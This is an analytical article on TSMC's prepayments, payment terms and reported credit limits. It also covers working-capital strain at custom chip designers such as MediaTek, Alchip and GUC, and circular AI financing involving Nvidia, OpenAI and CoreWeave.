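Suppose a designer buys $100 million of wafers a month on 30-day terms and has reserved capacity for another $1.2 billion next year. In the first case, the designer goes bankrupt owing a month's bills, and the foundry loses 60% of the unpaid bills it can't cover with money it already holds. In the second, the designer pays its bills but cancels next year's orders. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes the foundry can keep deposits and prepayments in both cases.

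| Arrangement | Loss on unpaid bills if the designer fails | Money the foundry keeps if the designer cancels next year's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 30-day terms | $60 million | None |
| $60 million credit limit, with cash on delivery above it | $36 million | None |
| 15-day terms | $30 million | None |
| Refundable deposit of $20 million | $48 million | $20 million |
| Capacity prepayment of $300 million | None | $300 million |

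The credit limit and the shorter terms reduce only payment risk. They don't protect the foundry against a drop in next year's orders, because the designer owes nothing for wafers the foundry hasn't made. If the designer had to pay the amount above its limit when it ordered, the foundry would also have some protection against cancellation, but only for orders already placed.

A deposit or prepayment can cover both risks, depending on the contract. TSMC does not disclose what happens to the money if a customer breaks its agreement, and a bankrupt customer's other creditors might dispute TSMC's right to keep it.

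A cancelled order can cost a foundry much more than an unpaid bill. Depreciation, which spreads the cost of buildings and machines over their useful lives, made up 42% of TSMC's production costs in the first half of 2026. TSMC writes off most machinery over five years, and this cost continues even if the machines stand idle. Another customer would probably take any capacity freed now. The risk of unsold capacity is greater for factories that open in a few years, when demand may have fallen, so a foundry has good reason to want money now for capacity it will provide later.

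A contract can also forbid cancellation. In *TSMC Wants To Make Intel Dependent On External Manufacturing*, the analyst Dylan Patel (2021) wrote that Intel had signed binding deals with TSMC that included harsh terms against cancelling. Such terms work well against a rich customer that changes its mind, but they are much less useful if the customer has run out of money. A prepayment protects the foundry better in that case because the foundry already has the cash.

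### From deposits to prepayments

In 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, TSMC began reserving capacity for customers mainly through prepayments. It had previously relied mainly on refundable deposits, Mayersen reported in *TSMC has received $4 billion from clients to reserve future manufacturing capacity*. By the end of September 2021 it held NT$642 million (US$23 million) in deposits and NT$106 billion (US$3.8 billion) in prepayments, which its accounts call "temporary receipts from customers".

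Deposits have been small since then. TSMC held NT$777 million in deposits at the end of June 2026 and received less than NT$9 million in new ones in the first half of the year. Its capacity prepayments stood at NT$234.2 billion, about 300 times as much as its deposits.

The table shows how the prepayments changed over time. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Gets Billions in Pre-Payments for Fab Capacity* gives the September 2021 total, and Patel gives the split for that date. The other figures come from TSMC's accounts, including its *2022 Annual Report* and *2023Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*. The last column shows how much of the balance TSMC classified as long-term, meaning it did not expect to settle that part within a year.

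| Date | Capacity prepayments | Long-term share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | NT$106.3 billion | 85% |
| December 2021 | NT$186.0 billion | 84% |
| December 2022 | NT$276.1 billion | 61% |
| December 2023 | NT$278.3 billion | 59% |
| December 2024 | NT$291.1 billion | 32% |
| June 2025 | NT$221.9 billion | 30% |
| December 2025 | NT$189.9 billion | 23% |
| June 2026 | NT$234.2 billion | 39% |

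Customers made most of the early prepayments for capacity more than a year away. The long-term share then fell as those agreements came closer to settlement, and the total dropped by about a third in 2025. A new round of long-term prepayments seems to have begun in 2026. The long-term portion more than doubled in six months, from NT$43.3 billion to NT$92.4 billion, while the rest fell slightly.

The total rose by NT$44 billion in those six months, but customers probably paid in much more. TSMC's cash flow statement shows an inflow of NT$102.5 billion from "other noncurrent liabilities", which are mostly long-term capacity prepayments. TSMC must have been refunding older prepayments, or deducting them from bills, at the same time.

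The balance has apparently grown even faster since June. 反熵's article gave a figure of NT$359.5 billion for the end of September, which would be 53% more than in June and well above any figure in the table. The article is probably describing the same item, because its growth rate since December is consistent with TSMC's own year-end figure for capacity prepayments. But TSMC has also grown. Prepayments were about 10% of its annual revenue at the end of 2024, and the September figure is about 8% of its revenue for the twelve months to June.

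### Why the balance does not prove the new policy

Eastmoney reported in November that customers prepay TSMC to keep capacity. TSMC's accounts confirm this, but the practice is five years old. The balance of these prepayments was also lower in June 2026 than at the end of 2024, long before anyone reported the credit limits.

Cash above the limit would probably not appear in this balance. If a customer pays on delivery, TSMC has no advance payment to record. If the customer pays for particular wafers when it orders them, the money most likely belongs under "contract liabilities", a separate item for goods that customers have paid for but not yet received. That item fell from NT$89.4 billion at the end of 2024 to NT$55.9 billion in June 2026. So even the large increase in capacity prepayments reported for September is little evidence either way on whether TSMC demands cash above a limit.

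The balance also doesn't show who paid, or why. In 2021, outsiders drew different conclusions from the same total. Mayersen guessed that Apple had paid the most, while Tom's Hardware thought AMD and Nvidia were likely candidates. Patel wrote that Apple did not prepay for capacity and that AMD and MediaTek paid TSMC almost nothing in advance. AMD had reported US$355 million of prepayments to its suppliers, but Patel thought most was for substrates, the base layers of chip packages.

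Nvidia made US$1.64 billion of advance payments to suppliers in one quarter of 2021 and committed to another US$1.79 billion. According to Patel, it was prepaying billions to TSMC because it wanted a lot of new capacity and had a history of moving orders between TSMC and Samsung. TSMC was willing to build for Apple without prepayments because it knew Apple's plans and was confident that Apple would buy the wafers.

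If Patel is right, the 2021 prepayments to TSMC had little to do with customers' ability to pay. Nvidia could pay, but TSMC had more reason to worry that Nvidia would cancel its orders and take them elsewhere.

Now suppose that Nvidia pays US$500 million to secure capacity for 2028, and that a group of small designers pays the same amount because TSMC won't reserve capacity for them on trust. TSMC's accounts would record each payment as US$500 million of temporary receipts. But Nvidia could still have 30 days to pay for each delivery, while the small designers might have to pay cash for theirs as well. Because TSMC publishes only the total, a reader couldn't tell how much of it came from strong demand for chips and how much from financially weak customers.

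The increase in long-term prepayments in early 2026 is somewhat better explained by customers securing future supply than by customers running out of credit. A chip designer that can't get credit for this month's wafers has little spare cash to tie up for more than a year. This is only weak evidence, though, because TSMC could also be asking financially weak customers for long-term commitments before it builds factories for them.

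TSMC's need for cash is unlikely to explain the increase. According to its accounts, it sold five-year bonds in Taiwan in 2026 at interest rates of 1.72% to 2.03%. Borrowing NT$234 billion at those rates would cost NT$4 billion to NT$5 billion a year, a tiny fraction of TSMC's profits. TSMC probably values the commitment that comes with a prepayment more than the money.

### Did TSMC shorten its payment terms?

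The 2022 report that TSMC would cut its payment period from 30 days to 15 was partly right. According to TSMC's *2019 Annual Report*, customers could pay within 30 days of either the invoice date or the end of the month in which they were billed. TSMC described the same terms at the end of 2022, but its 2023 accounts changed the second option to 15 to 30 days from the end of the month. By the end of 2025, TSMC gave that option as 15 days. The range in the 2023 accounts suggests that TSMC moved some customers to the new terms before others.

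The first option, 30 days from the invoice date, did not change. For customers on the second, an invoice dated March 1 used to be due on April 30 and is now due on April 15. If deliveries are spread evenly over the month, these customers used to have about 45 days to pay on average and now have about 30. The Taipei Times described a much stricter plan, with payment due 15 days after the customer received its chips. The newspaper's source may have left out the words "from the end of the month", or TSMC may have softened the plan.

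The change had no visible effect at first. TSMC took an average of 34.7 days to collect payment in 2022 and 36.7 days in 2023. The average was 25 days in the third quarter of 2025 and 28 days in the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with a gradual switch to the shorter terms. But quarterly and annual averages aren't strictly comparable, and TSMC's customer mix also changed a great deal in those years.

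TSMC had a stronger financial reason to speed up payment in 2022 than it has now. It planned to spend US$40 billion to US$44 billion on factories and equipment that year, and its chairman, Mark Liu, said this was reducing free cash flow, the money left over after such spending. The Taipei Times reported free cash flow of NT$110 billion for the first quarter of 2022. In the first half of 2026, it averaged about NT$318 billion a quarter, calculated from TSMC's accounts, even though the company was spending far more on factories. If TSMC has become stricter about payment this year, it is more likely to be worried about its customers' finances than its own.

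The earlier episode also makes TSMC's silence about the credit limits less suspicious. In 2022 it told the Taipei Times that it did "not comment on such questions", but a milder version of the change later appeared in its accounts. This is only one precedent, and individual credit limits would be harder to detect, because the accounts describe the payment terms TSMC grants "in principle". It could demand cash from a few designers without changing that description.

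## Why custom chip designers run short of cash

Even on TSMC's ordinary terms, a custom chip designer usually has to pay for its wafers before the chips go through advanced packaging and the client pays for them. The larger the order, the more money the designer has to find in the meantime. According to STAR Market Daily, the amount of purchases that a designer's balance sheet can support is becoming a bottleneck to expansion.

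### The gap in days and dollars

Suppose a designer buys $600 million of wafers a year and sells the finished chips for $1.2 billion. It pays TSMC 30 days after the wafers are complete, which is one of TSMC's standard terms. The other numbers in this example are invented. Packaging and testing take 75 days and the client pays 45 days after delivery, so the client's money arrives 120 days after the wafers are complete and 90 days after the designer paid for them. The designer buys about $1.64 million of wafers a day, so it has about $148 million tied up at any time.

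The $148 million is part of the designer's working capital, the money a company has tied up between paying its suppliers and collecting from its customers. By the time the client makes its first payment, the designer has to pay for the next wafers, so it gets the $148 million back only when orders shrink or stop.

| When the designer pays for wafers | Time until the client pays | Cash tied up |
|---|---|---|
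| 30 days after completion | 90 days | $148 million |
| On completion | 120 days | $197 million |
| 120 days before completion | 240 days | $395 million |

If TSMC gave this designer no credit and required payment on completion, the designer would need an extra $49 million in cash. With a credit limit of $25 million, about half of what the designer normally owes, it would need about $24 million extra. Paying 120 days before completion, roughly when work on an AI processor begins, would require an extra $247 million. The demand could therefore be a minor problem or a serious one, depending on when the cash is due.

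The client's payment terms can matter as much as TSMC's, and 45 days may be optimistic. Enflame, a Chinese AI chip company, usually gives internet companies 45 to 90 days to pay, according to its listing documents, which 反熵 cites. Some of Enflame's data center projects pay in stages as construction and acceptance progress. If the client in the example took 90 days, the designer would need another $74 million, more than losing all its TSMC credit would add. A month's wait for memory chips would add $49 million, even if everyone paid on time.

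The example leaves out the cost of packaging and memory. If the designer also bought $300 million of memory a year and paid for it 60 days before the client paid, that would tie up another $49 million.

### How growth uses up profit

Suppose the same designer makes a profit of $60 million a year, or 5% of its sales. If its orders double, its profit doubles to $120 million, but the cash tied up in wafers rises by $148 million. The designer ends the year $28 million short of cash despite the higher profit.

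The fastest growth the designer can fund by itself is the rate at which a year's profit equals the extra cash that growth ties up. On 30-day terms, this maximum growth rate in orders, g, satisfies 60 × (1 + g) = 148 × g, so g is about 68%. The table gives the maximum for other payment terms and for a designer whose profit is 10% of sales.

| When the designer pays for wafers | Fastest growth at 5% profit | Fastest growth at 10% profit |
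|---|---|---|
| 30 days after completion | 68% | 429% |
| On completion | 44% | 155% |
| 120 days before completion | 18% | 44% |

These figures are generous because they assume the designer pays no dividends and collects all its profit within the year. Even so, a designer that earns 10% could fund almost any realistic growth on ordinary terms, and could more than double its orders if it paid on completion. It would have trouble only if it had to pay before production. A designer with thin margins would have trouble much sooner, whatever TSMC does.

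### MediaTek and Alchip

MediaTek is best known for smartphone chips and has only just begun shipping its first custom AI chip. According to TMTPost's *联发科拟筹集14亿美元贷款，配合多家科技大厂自行开发AI芯片的需求*, MediaTek expects its custom AI chip business to bring in US$2.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, roughly its first full quarter of shipments. It expects about US$16 billion in 2027, an average of about US$4 billion a quarter, which is 60% more than in the fourth quarter of 2026.

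On August 31, MediaTek priced a US$3.9 billion convertible bond, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. The company called it the largest overseas convertible in the history of Taiwan's capital market (Liu, *Nvidia takes US$3.5 billion of MediaTek's record...*, 2026). MediaTek said that Nvidia bought US$3.5 billion of it (Focus Taiwan, *Nvidia invests US$3.5B in MediaTek's record US$3.9B bond offering*, 2026). TrendForce reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought an undisclosed amount (*NVIDIA’s First Investment in a Taiwan-Listed Firm in Spotlight*, 2026).

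The bond pays no interest and matures in September 2031, according to *엔비디아-미디어텍 35억달러 동맹 ② '신의 한 수' 두 배 랠리 예고* (황, 2026). MediaTek can therefore use the money interest-free for up to five years, although its existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company if the lenders convert the debt into shares.

By the end of November, MediaTek was also negotiating a loan of about NT$45 billion (US$1.4 billion) with several banks. TMTPost reported that the loan was for general working capital, which could include wafer purchases but also covers most other day-to-day expenses.

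Alchip specializes in custom chips and has no smartphone business to fall back on. It expects growth in 2027 from a 3-nanometer AI accelerator and from a project for a new US customer, according to TechSpot. Revenue from the US project should begin in the second quarter and reach about US$1 billion by the end of the year.

Alchip raised money twice in 2026. In May it completed a NT$2.36 billion (about US$74 million) private share sale that shareholders had approved a year earlier, according to Washinmura's *Alchip-KY Announces Full Receipt of Funds and Capital Increase Base Date* (2026). On June 25, Alchip (2026) announced that it was selling 4 million new shares to overseas investors for US$510 million.

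Alchip's press release said the money from the June sale would mainly support growth, including developing advanced technology. A month earlier, its board had said the money was for buying materials in foreign currency, according to Washinmura's *3661 Alchip* (2026). Both may be true, and for a company without factories, "materials" probably means mostly wafers, packaging and memory. But the board's wording is poor evidence of pressure from TSMC, because it seems to be standard. WT Microelectronics (2026), a chip distributor, gave nearly the same purpose for most of the US$935 million it raised in September.

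The terms of the June sale also suggest that Alchip was not desperate for cash. Its board had approved selling 4 million to 6 million shares, and the company sold the minimum, even though investors wanted about ten times as many as it offered. Another 2 million shares at the same price would have raised US$255 million.

### GUC and its largest supplier

GUC's revenue was NT$25.3 billion (about US$790 million) in the first half of 2026, up 93% from a year before, according to TechNews' *年增 103.72%！創意 6 月營收 49.29 億元，看好 ASIC 後市* (2026). About 81% came from wafer products, which a foundry makes for GUC to sell to its clients, and the rest came from design work and licenses. TechSpot reported that investors expect Google's Axion, Microsoft's Cobalt 200 and Horizon, and Tesla's AI5 to add to GUC's revenue in 2027, followed by Amazon's Graviton in 2028. Several of these, including Axion and Graviton,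 are general-purpose server processors, so GUC's growth doesn't come only from AI accelerators.

By the calculation above, a designer that earns 5% of sales could not fund 93% growth on any of the three payment terms. One that earns 10% could, unless it had to pay before production. STAR Market Daily reports that GUC, like MediaTek and Alchip, is raising money, but doesn't say how much GUC raised, when, or from whom.

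GUC is also the designer for which the reported policy is hardest to explain, because TSMC owns 35% of it. TSMC presumably knows GUC's finances and clients better than those of most customers of GUC's size, so it has less need to demand cash to find out whether GUC's orders are sound. If GUC had to borrow $100 million at 5% to pay TSMC sooner, TSMC would also bear about $1.75 million of the $5 million in annual interest through its shares.

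A share sale by GUC would also be awkward, because TSMC could end up funding part of the cash it wanted from GUC. To keep its 35% stake, TSMC would have to buy 35% of the new shares, and GUC might then use the money to pay TSMC for wafers.

TSMC has reasons to treat GUC like any other customer. Its 35% stake doesn't make GUC's debts any safer, and if GUC failed, TSMC would lose money on both its shares and its unpaid invoices. Alchip, which competes with GUC and also buys from TSMC, would have good reason to object if GUC got easier terms.

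TSMC's accounts show no sign that it had cut GUC's credit by the summer. The amount owed to TSMC by related parties, which include GUC, grew by about 126% in the year to June 2026, to NT$5.2 billion. It grew somewhat faster than GUC's revenue and exceeded GUC's June revenue of NT$4.9 billion. If GUC owed most of this money, it was still buying on normal credit and probably stocking up for larger sales later in the year.

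GUC might eventually get help from a richer partner. In June there was talk of a tie-up with MediaTek (Chen, 2026, *MediaTek-Global Unichip tie-up talk puts TSMC's AI ASIC ecosystem on watch*). If MediaTek financially backed GUC's orders, GUC's own balance sheet would matter less to TSMC.

### How far the money would go

The example gives a rough idea of how much cash these companies need. The table assumes that wafers cost half of what clients pay, and uses the same packaging time and client payment terms. For GUC, it doubles wafer sales from the first half of 2026. For Alchip, it covers only the new US project, at the yearly rate implied by US$1 billion of revenue in nine months.

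| | MediaTek, custom AI chips in 2027 | GUC, wafer products in 2026 | Alchip, new US project in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales at a yearly rate | US$16 billion | US$1.3 billion | US$1.3 billion |
| Cash tied up if it pays after 30 days | US$2.0 billion | US$160 million | US$160 million |
| Cash tied up if it pays on completion | US$2.6 billion | US$210 million | US$220 million |
| Cash tied up if it pays 120 days before completion | US$5.3 billion | US$420 million | US$440 million |
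| Raised or under negotiation in 2026 | US$5.3 billion | No amount reported | US$584 million |

These estimates could easily be wrong by half, since wafer costs and contract terms are private. They also leave out the cash each company already had and the cash it needs for other products. But they suggest that MediaTek and Alchip have raised enough to pay TSMC on completion, with plenty left over. Only payment before production would use up most of the money.

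The designers' growth is enough to explain why they raised this money, and the dates don't suggest that they were responding to a new rule in November. Alchip sold its shares almost five months before the *Commercial Times* report, and MediaTek priced its bond 11 weeks before it, though TSMC may have warned them privately. 反熵 also connects the recent bond sales and bank loans to the cash gap, and attributes them to expansion. Of these deals, only MediaTek's bank loan could plausibly be a reaction to the reported policy, and the US$16 billion of sales that MediaTek expects explains it equally well.

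### Other companies in the middle

Broadcom, which develops the TPU with Google, also has to fund the months between wafer production and payment. But it is much larger than Alchip or GUC, and its networking chips and business software bring in cash while custom chips are still in production. Marvell, another American custom chip designer, also has income from other products, though it is much smaller than Broadcom. STAR Market Daily mentions neither company among those raising money, but its list covers only Taiwan, so their absence reveals little about how they are coping.

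Server makers offer a better test because they are in a similar position but don't order the processors from TSMC. Quanta, one of the largest, has to pay for components in US dollars and collects from its clients only after delivering the assembled servers. ETtoday's *廣達才剛GDR、緯創接棒 專家釋疑「老AI開槓桿會是新常態？」* (2026) describes the same pattern as in custom chips, with larger orders requiring more money upfront. Quanta's revenue in the first half of 2026 rose more than 80% from a year earlier. Its liabilities reached 87% of its assets in the first quarter, and its net interest cost roughly doubled from a year earlier to NT$2.1 billion. In July it sold about US$2.2 billion of new shares overseas.

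Even a company as large as the server maker Quanta, which took in more than NT$1 trillion in the second quarter, can run short of cash if its capital and profit are small relative to its orders. Server makers are known for gross margins of only 3% to 4%, which leaves very little profit to fund growth. Custom chip designers generally earn more on each dollar of sales, but a single new project can be large compared with the rest of their business.

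The cash shortage therefore doesn't seem unique to custom chips, and TSMC's terms can't be its main cause. It affects companies that buy expensive parts, add their own work and wait for a client to pay, especially fast-growing ones. Broadcom is in the same position but has more of its own cash to cover the wait.

### Higher wafer prices in 2027

The wafer price increases of 10% to more than 20% expected in early 2027 will add to the strain. If Taiwanese chip designers can't pass them on, their gross margins could fall by 4 to 5 percentage points, TechSpot reported.

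In the example, a 10% increase would add $60 million to the designer's yearly wafer bill. That is 5% of its sales, close to TechSpot's estimate, and would eliminate its profit at the lower margin. A 20% increase would turn that $60 million profit into a $60 million loss.

Passing the 20% increase in wafer prices on to the client would preserve the designer's profit but tie up more of its cash. On 30-day terms, the designer pays TSMC 90 days before the client pays, so the amount tied up would rise from $148 million to $178 million. If it had to pay TSMC 120 days before completion, the amount would rise from $395 million to $473 million.

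Designers are trying to agree on new prices with their clients in the few months before the higher costs reach finished products, which should happen around March or April. MediaTek had already sent its customers notice of price increases in June, with larger ones likely for products in short supply, according to *MediaTek issues official price hike notice* (Liu, 2026).

TSMC's own increase may be smaller than these figures, which cover several foundries. The research firm TrendForce forecasts price increases of 5% to 20% across the industry, according to TechSpot. It expects the sharpest increases for 8-inch wafers, but foundries make advanced AI processors on 12-inch wafers, whose prices will vary by process. *TSMC's pricing power stays intact as AI demand keeps fabs full* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said only that the company did not rule out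 moderate price adjustments. Huang cited inflation and the cost of expanding overseas.

The increases could also push more companies into custom chips. Prices are hardest to raise on cheap chips, and TechSpot reported that some Taiwanese designers would rather drop products than absorb the cost, and use their wafers for more valuable chips such as advanced ASICs. This might protect their margins, but it would also tie up more of their money in products that need advanced packaging, so they would wait longer to be paid.

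### Ways to share the burden

STAR Market Daily reported that the purchases a designer can afford depend partly on whether its client shares responsibility for payment. The client can share it most simply by paying part of the price early. If the client in the example paid half the price when the wafers were complete, the designer would have enough to pay for the wafers 30 days before TSMC's bill was due, so they would no longer tie up any of its cash. If TSMC required payment 120 days before completion, the designer would still need $197 million, unless the client paid even sooner.

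A cloud company has some reason to pay the designer in advance, since it needs the chips and usually has far more money than the designer. But it would take on a risk similar to the one TSMC is reportedly trying to avoid. If the designer went bankrupt after receiving the money, the cloud company might get neither its chips nor a refund. A client can also help by investing in the designer. Alphabet's purchase of MediaTek bonds may have helped in this way, because Google uses custom AI processors, although the bonds don't tie the money to any particular chip.

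The client can instead buy the wafers directly from TSMC and pay the designer only for its work. The designer then has no cash gap to cover and doesn't need a large credit limit, but it loses much of its revenue. Without its wafer products, GUC's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have been about NT$4.9 billion instead of NT$25.3 billion. Its profit would fall by much less, since it would no longer pay for the wafers, but it would lose whatever it earns by reselling them. Dealing directly with TSMC could also make it easier for the client to replace the designer on the next chip.

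A guarantee requires less cash because the client or a bank only promises to pay TSMC if the designer doesn't. TSMC can then base the credit limit on the guarantor's finances. In the example, this could reduce the cash the designer needs by up to $49 million by restoring its 30 days of credit. The designer would still need the other $148 million because it would have to pay TSMC long before its client paid. A guarantee from the client is more useful than one from a bank, which would charge a fee and might lend the designer less in return.

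Bank credit can cover the rest. The designer can borrow against its general finances, as MediaTek is reportedly planning to do, or sell its clients' invoices to a bank as soon as it delivers the chips. At any time, the client in the example owes the designer $148 million for 45 days of sales, the same amount the designer has tied up in wafers on ordinary terms. Borrowing that amount at 5% interest would cost $7.4 million a year, about an eighth of the designer's profit at the lower margin. Borrowing $395 million would cost almost $20 million a year, or a third of that profit. A designer could survive either expense if a bank were willing to lend.

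How easily a chip designer can meet TSMC's demand depends heavily on who its client is. A bank will readily buy an invoice that Google or Microsoft has to pay, and TSMC would probably accept a guarantee from either. If the client is a young AI company or a neocloud with large debts, a bank will be much less willing to buy the invoice, and the client may have no cash to pay early.

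## Borrowed money and circular financing behind AI chip orders

A well-run custom chip designer can still fail to pay TSMC if its client depends on borrowed money and the lenders withdraw funding. STAR Market Daily linked the reported credit limits to worries about circular financing, but it did not quote anyone at TSMC giving those worries as the reason, so the link may be the newspaper's own.

### Loans, vendor financing and circular deals

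In a debt-financed purchase, the buyer borrows from a bank or bond investors. Kahn (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* that the neocloud Lambda bought Nvidia chips with loans secured on those chips. If Lambda stops repaying the loans, the lenders can take the chips, but Nvidia has already been paid.

In vendor financing, the seller provides the credit and loses money if the buyer fails. TSMC's 30-day terms are a mild form of this. Nvidia gives some customers much longer. According to its report for the quarter to July 26, 2026, payment is generally due shortly after delivery, but customers with good credit ratings can get between 90 days and a year for large data center projects. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that Nvidia's average collection time had risen from 45 to 60 days and that customers owed it $63 billion.

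A deal is circular when the seller's money or guarantee helps the customer buy the seller's products. Nvidia's relationship with CoreWeave is an example. In September 2025, Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave, a stake worth around $3 billion, and had agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. Kahn estimated that CoreWeave had spent about $7.5 billion on Nvidia's chips.

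Not all large deals between AI companies are circular. In Wu and LaMattina's *Nvidia's US$750B Deals Spark AI Circular Financing Fears*, the analyst Rolf Bulk distinguishes Nvidia's agreement with the memory maker SK Hynix, which is mainly a supply deal, from its support for OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips. More than $500 billion of the $750 billion in that title was the partnership with SK Hynix's parent company, according to Cailianshe's *英伟达五年期CDS创纪录狂飙，AI循环融资担忧彻底引爆？* (2026), so about two thirds of the total was not circular in Bulk's sense.

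Even a circular deal usually needs a lot of outside money. Kahn cites a NewStreet Research estimate that every $10 billion Nvidia invests in OpenAI would bring Nvidia $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. Even if OpenAI spent the whole investment on those chips, it would have to find the other $25 billion from its own customers, lenders or other investors. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the chips would cost it less than $9 billion, so it would be about $16 billion ahead even if its OpenAI shares became worthless.

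TSMC's 35% stake in GUC also fits the definition of circular financing, since GUC buys wafers from TSMC. Such deals are most dangerous when little money comes in from outside. This one is less worrying because GUC's expected projects include chips for Google and Microsoft, which can pay with money they earn elsewhere.

### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data center in southern Ohio. Nvidia was also reportedly considering financing OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips. The guarantee would let the data center's developer borrow on better terms than it could with only OpenAI backing the project, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*.

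The companies signed a much smaller deal on August 17. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that the guarantee shrank from about $250 billion to "less than $120 billion" and finally to a cap of $105 billion. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy, and became the exclusive chip provider for the first phase.

The deal is a residual value guarantee, which means Nvidia promises that the completed buildings will be worth a certain amount. According to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy then has to look for a new tenant at the same price and, if it can't find one, try to sell the site. Nvidia pays any remaining shortfall. If Nvidia had guaranteed $10 billion for one building and SB Energy could sell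 it for only $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion.

OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays out. But Nvidia would need repayment only after OpenAI had defaulted, when OpenAI would be least able to pay. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) describes a broader guarantee than Dina does, covering part of the lease and power payments as well as the site's minimum value.

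The Ohio deal can't account for much of TSMC's current orders. The site's first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and TSMC would probably make most of the chips in the year before that. If OpenAI ran into trouble, the guarantee would matter more to the capacity TSMC is building now than to what its customers owe this month.

### The $500 billion plan and later deals

In August Nvidia also announced a plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The investors would buy chips and data centers and lease them to AI companies. Huang then clarified that $500 billion was a target for several years, not a single fund or Nvidia's own money, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market*. Nvidia would guarantee up to 25% of the residual value on certain deals. Nvidia described the plan as "subject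 to definitive agreements", so the announcement didn't mean anyone had lent the money yet.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, later said the company would provide credit support for nearly two gigawatts of computing for another AI lab, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026). In October, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gave a total far above the $3.5 billion of neocloud lease guarantees in Nvidia's July accounts. The larger figure must include other kinds of support, newer deals, or both.

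Nvidia may now be reducing such financing. On November 16, the same day as the *Commercial Times* report about TSMC, *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had begun to reduce it before he resigned, and that Kress, the interim chief executive, was expected to limit it. Huang's return a week later makes Nvidia's next steps harder to predict. If Nvidia does withdraw support, neoclouds will find it harder to borrow, and TSMC will have more reason to doubt orders that depend on these companies.

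By December, the Ohio guarantee was a signed contract, while the $500 billion was still a target. The rating agency S&P warned on November 25 that it would very likely lower Nvidia's AA credit rating, probably by one step. But it cited management turmoil and weaker corporate governance, according to trend.at's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026). A one-step cut would still leave Nvidia with a very strong rating.

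### What the credit market expected

A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a company fails to repay its debt, so its price works like an insurance premium. Traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percent of the insured debt per year. At 82 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $82,000 a year.

The price also gives a rough estimate of the chance of default. If lenders would lose 60% of their money, as in the earlier example of a failed chip designer, the yearly chance is the yearly price divided by 60%. CoreWeave's record price of 1,194.5 basis points implies about 20% a year, or more than 60% over five years. Stanciuc (2026) also put the five-year chance at more than 60% in *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs no backstop*. The table applies the same calculation to other prices.

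| Company and date in 2026 | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, start of July | $40,000 | 3% |
| Nvidia, late July | $82,000 | 7% |
| Oracle, late July | $215,000 | 16% |
| CoreWeave, June | $452,000 | 31% |
| CoreWeave, October 15 | $1,194,500 | 63% |

These percentages probably overstate the risk, because sellers of insurance want a profit and few people trade some of these contracts. The price of insuring Nvidia's debt eased after Huang's August clarification but was rising again by October. According to MarketWatch's *Why Nvidia's stock is dodging the AI credit scare* (2026), that price probably didn't reflect much credit risk, given how fast Nvidia's revenue and profit had grown.

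The July jump reflected investors' worries about AI debt in general, not just Nvidia's deals. They were also worried about the debt of companies that had no part in the Ohio project. Cailianshe reported that prices for Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom also reached records within days.

CoreWeave's numbers are more alarming. The cost of insuring its debt more than doubled between June and mid-October, and it reached a record high on the day Huang said the company was getting stronger and needed no support from Nvidia. If TSMC became more worried about AI borrowers during these months, it had good reason. TSMC's June accounts, which showed a smaller allowance per dollar of credit, came too early to reflect this.

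### Nvidia's defense and its critics

Asked whether the Ohio deal was circular, Huang replied, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease", according to The State of AI. Kress told investors in August that "we're not making loans" and that independent lenders assess each deal, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. Nvidia's guarantees for neoclouds also shrink as these companies pay their leases, and the companies have set aside $712 million to cover part of Nvidia's possible losses.

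Huang's answer applies if the project goes well, but the critics mainly worry that Nvidia would have to pay if it doesn't. Nvidia has also put roughly $50 billion into leading AI labs, so OpenAI could use Nvidia's investment to pay some of the rent. Kress is right that a guarantee isn't a loan, but letting a customer pay a year after delivery has much the same effect as lending it money.

Other defenders point to the demand for AI and the strength of the companies behind it. In DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, says the investment boom seems to rest on genuine demand and he doesn't see these ties as a risk to the whole industry. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring, is more worried about higher interest rates, because many AI companies won't make much money for years.

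The investor Michael Burry argues that chips lose value too quickly for lenders to rely on their resale price. His argument is a serious problem for the $500 billion plan, which treats chips as long-lived assets that lenders can finance like buildings. It matters less for the Ohio guarantee, which covers land, power and buildings. The short-seller Jim Chanos compared the $500 billion plan to the financial engineering before the 2008 crash. The Bank of England has warned that banks can see little of their indirect exposure to heavily indebted AI companies.

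The telecom crash of 2001 is a useful comparison. Kahn reports that Cisco and Nortel had each lent customers more than 10% of a year's revenue, and that loans by the five largest equipment makers exceeded 123% of their combined earnings. Many of those customers then went bankrupt. In August 2026, Nvidia's maximum exposure through guarantees was $108.5 billion. At its latest quarterly rate, that is about 23% of a year's revenue but only about 42% of a year's profit.

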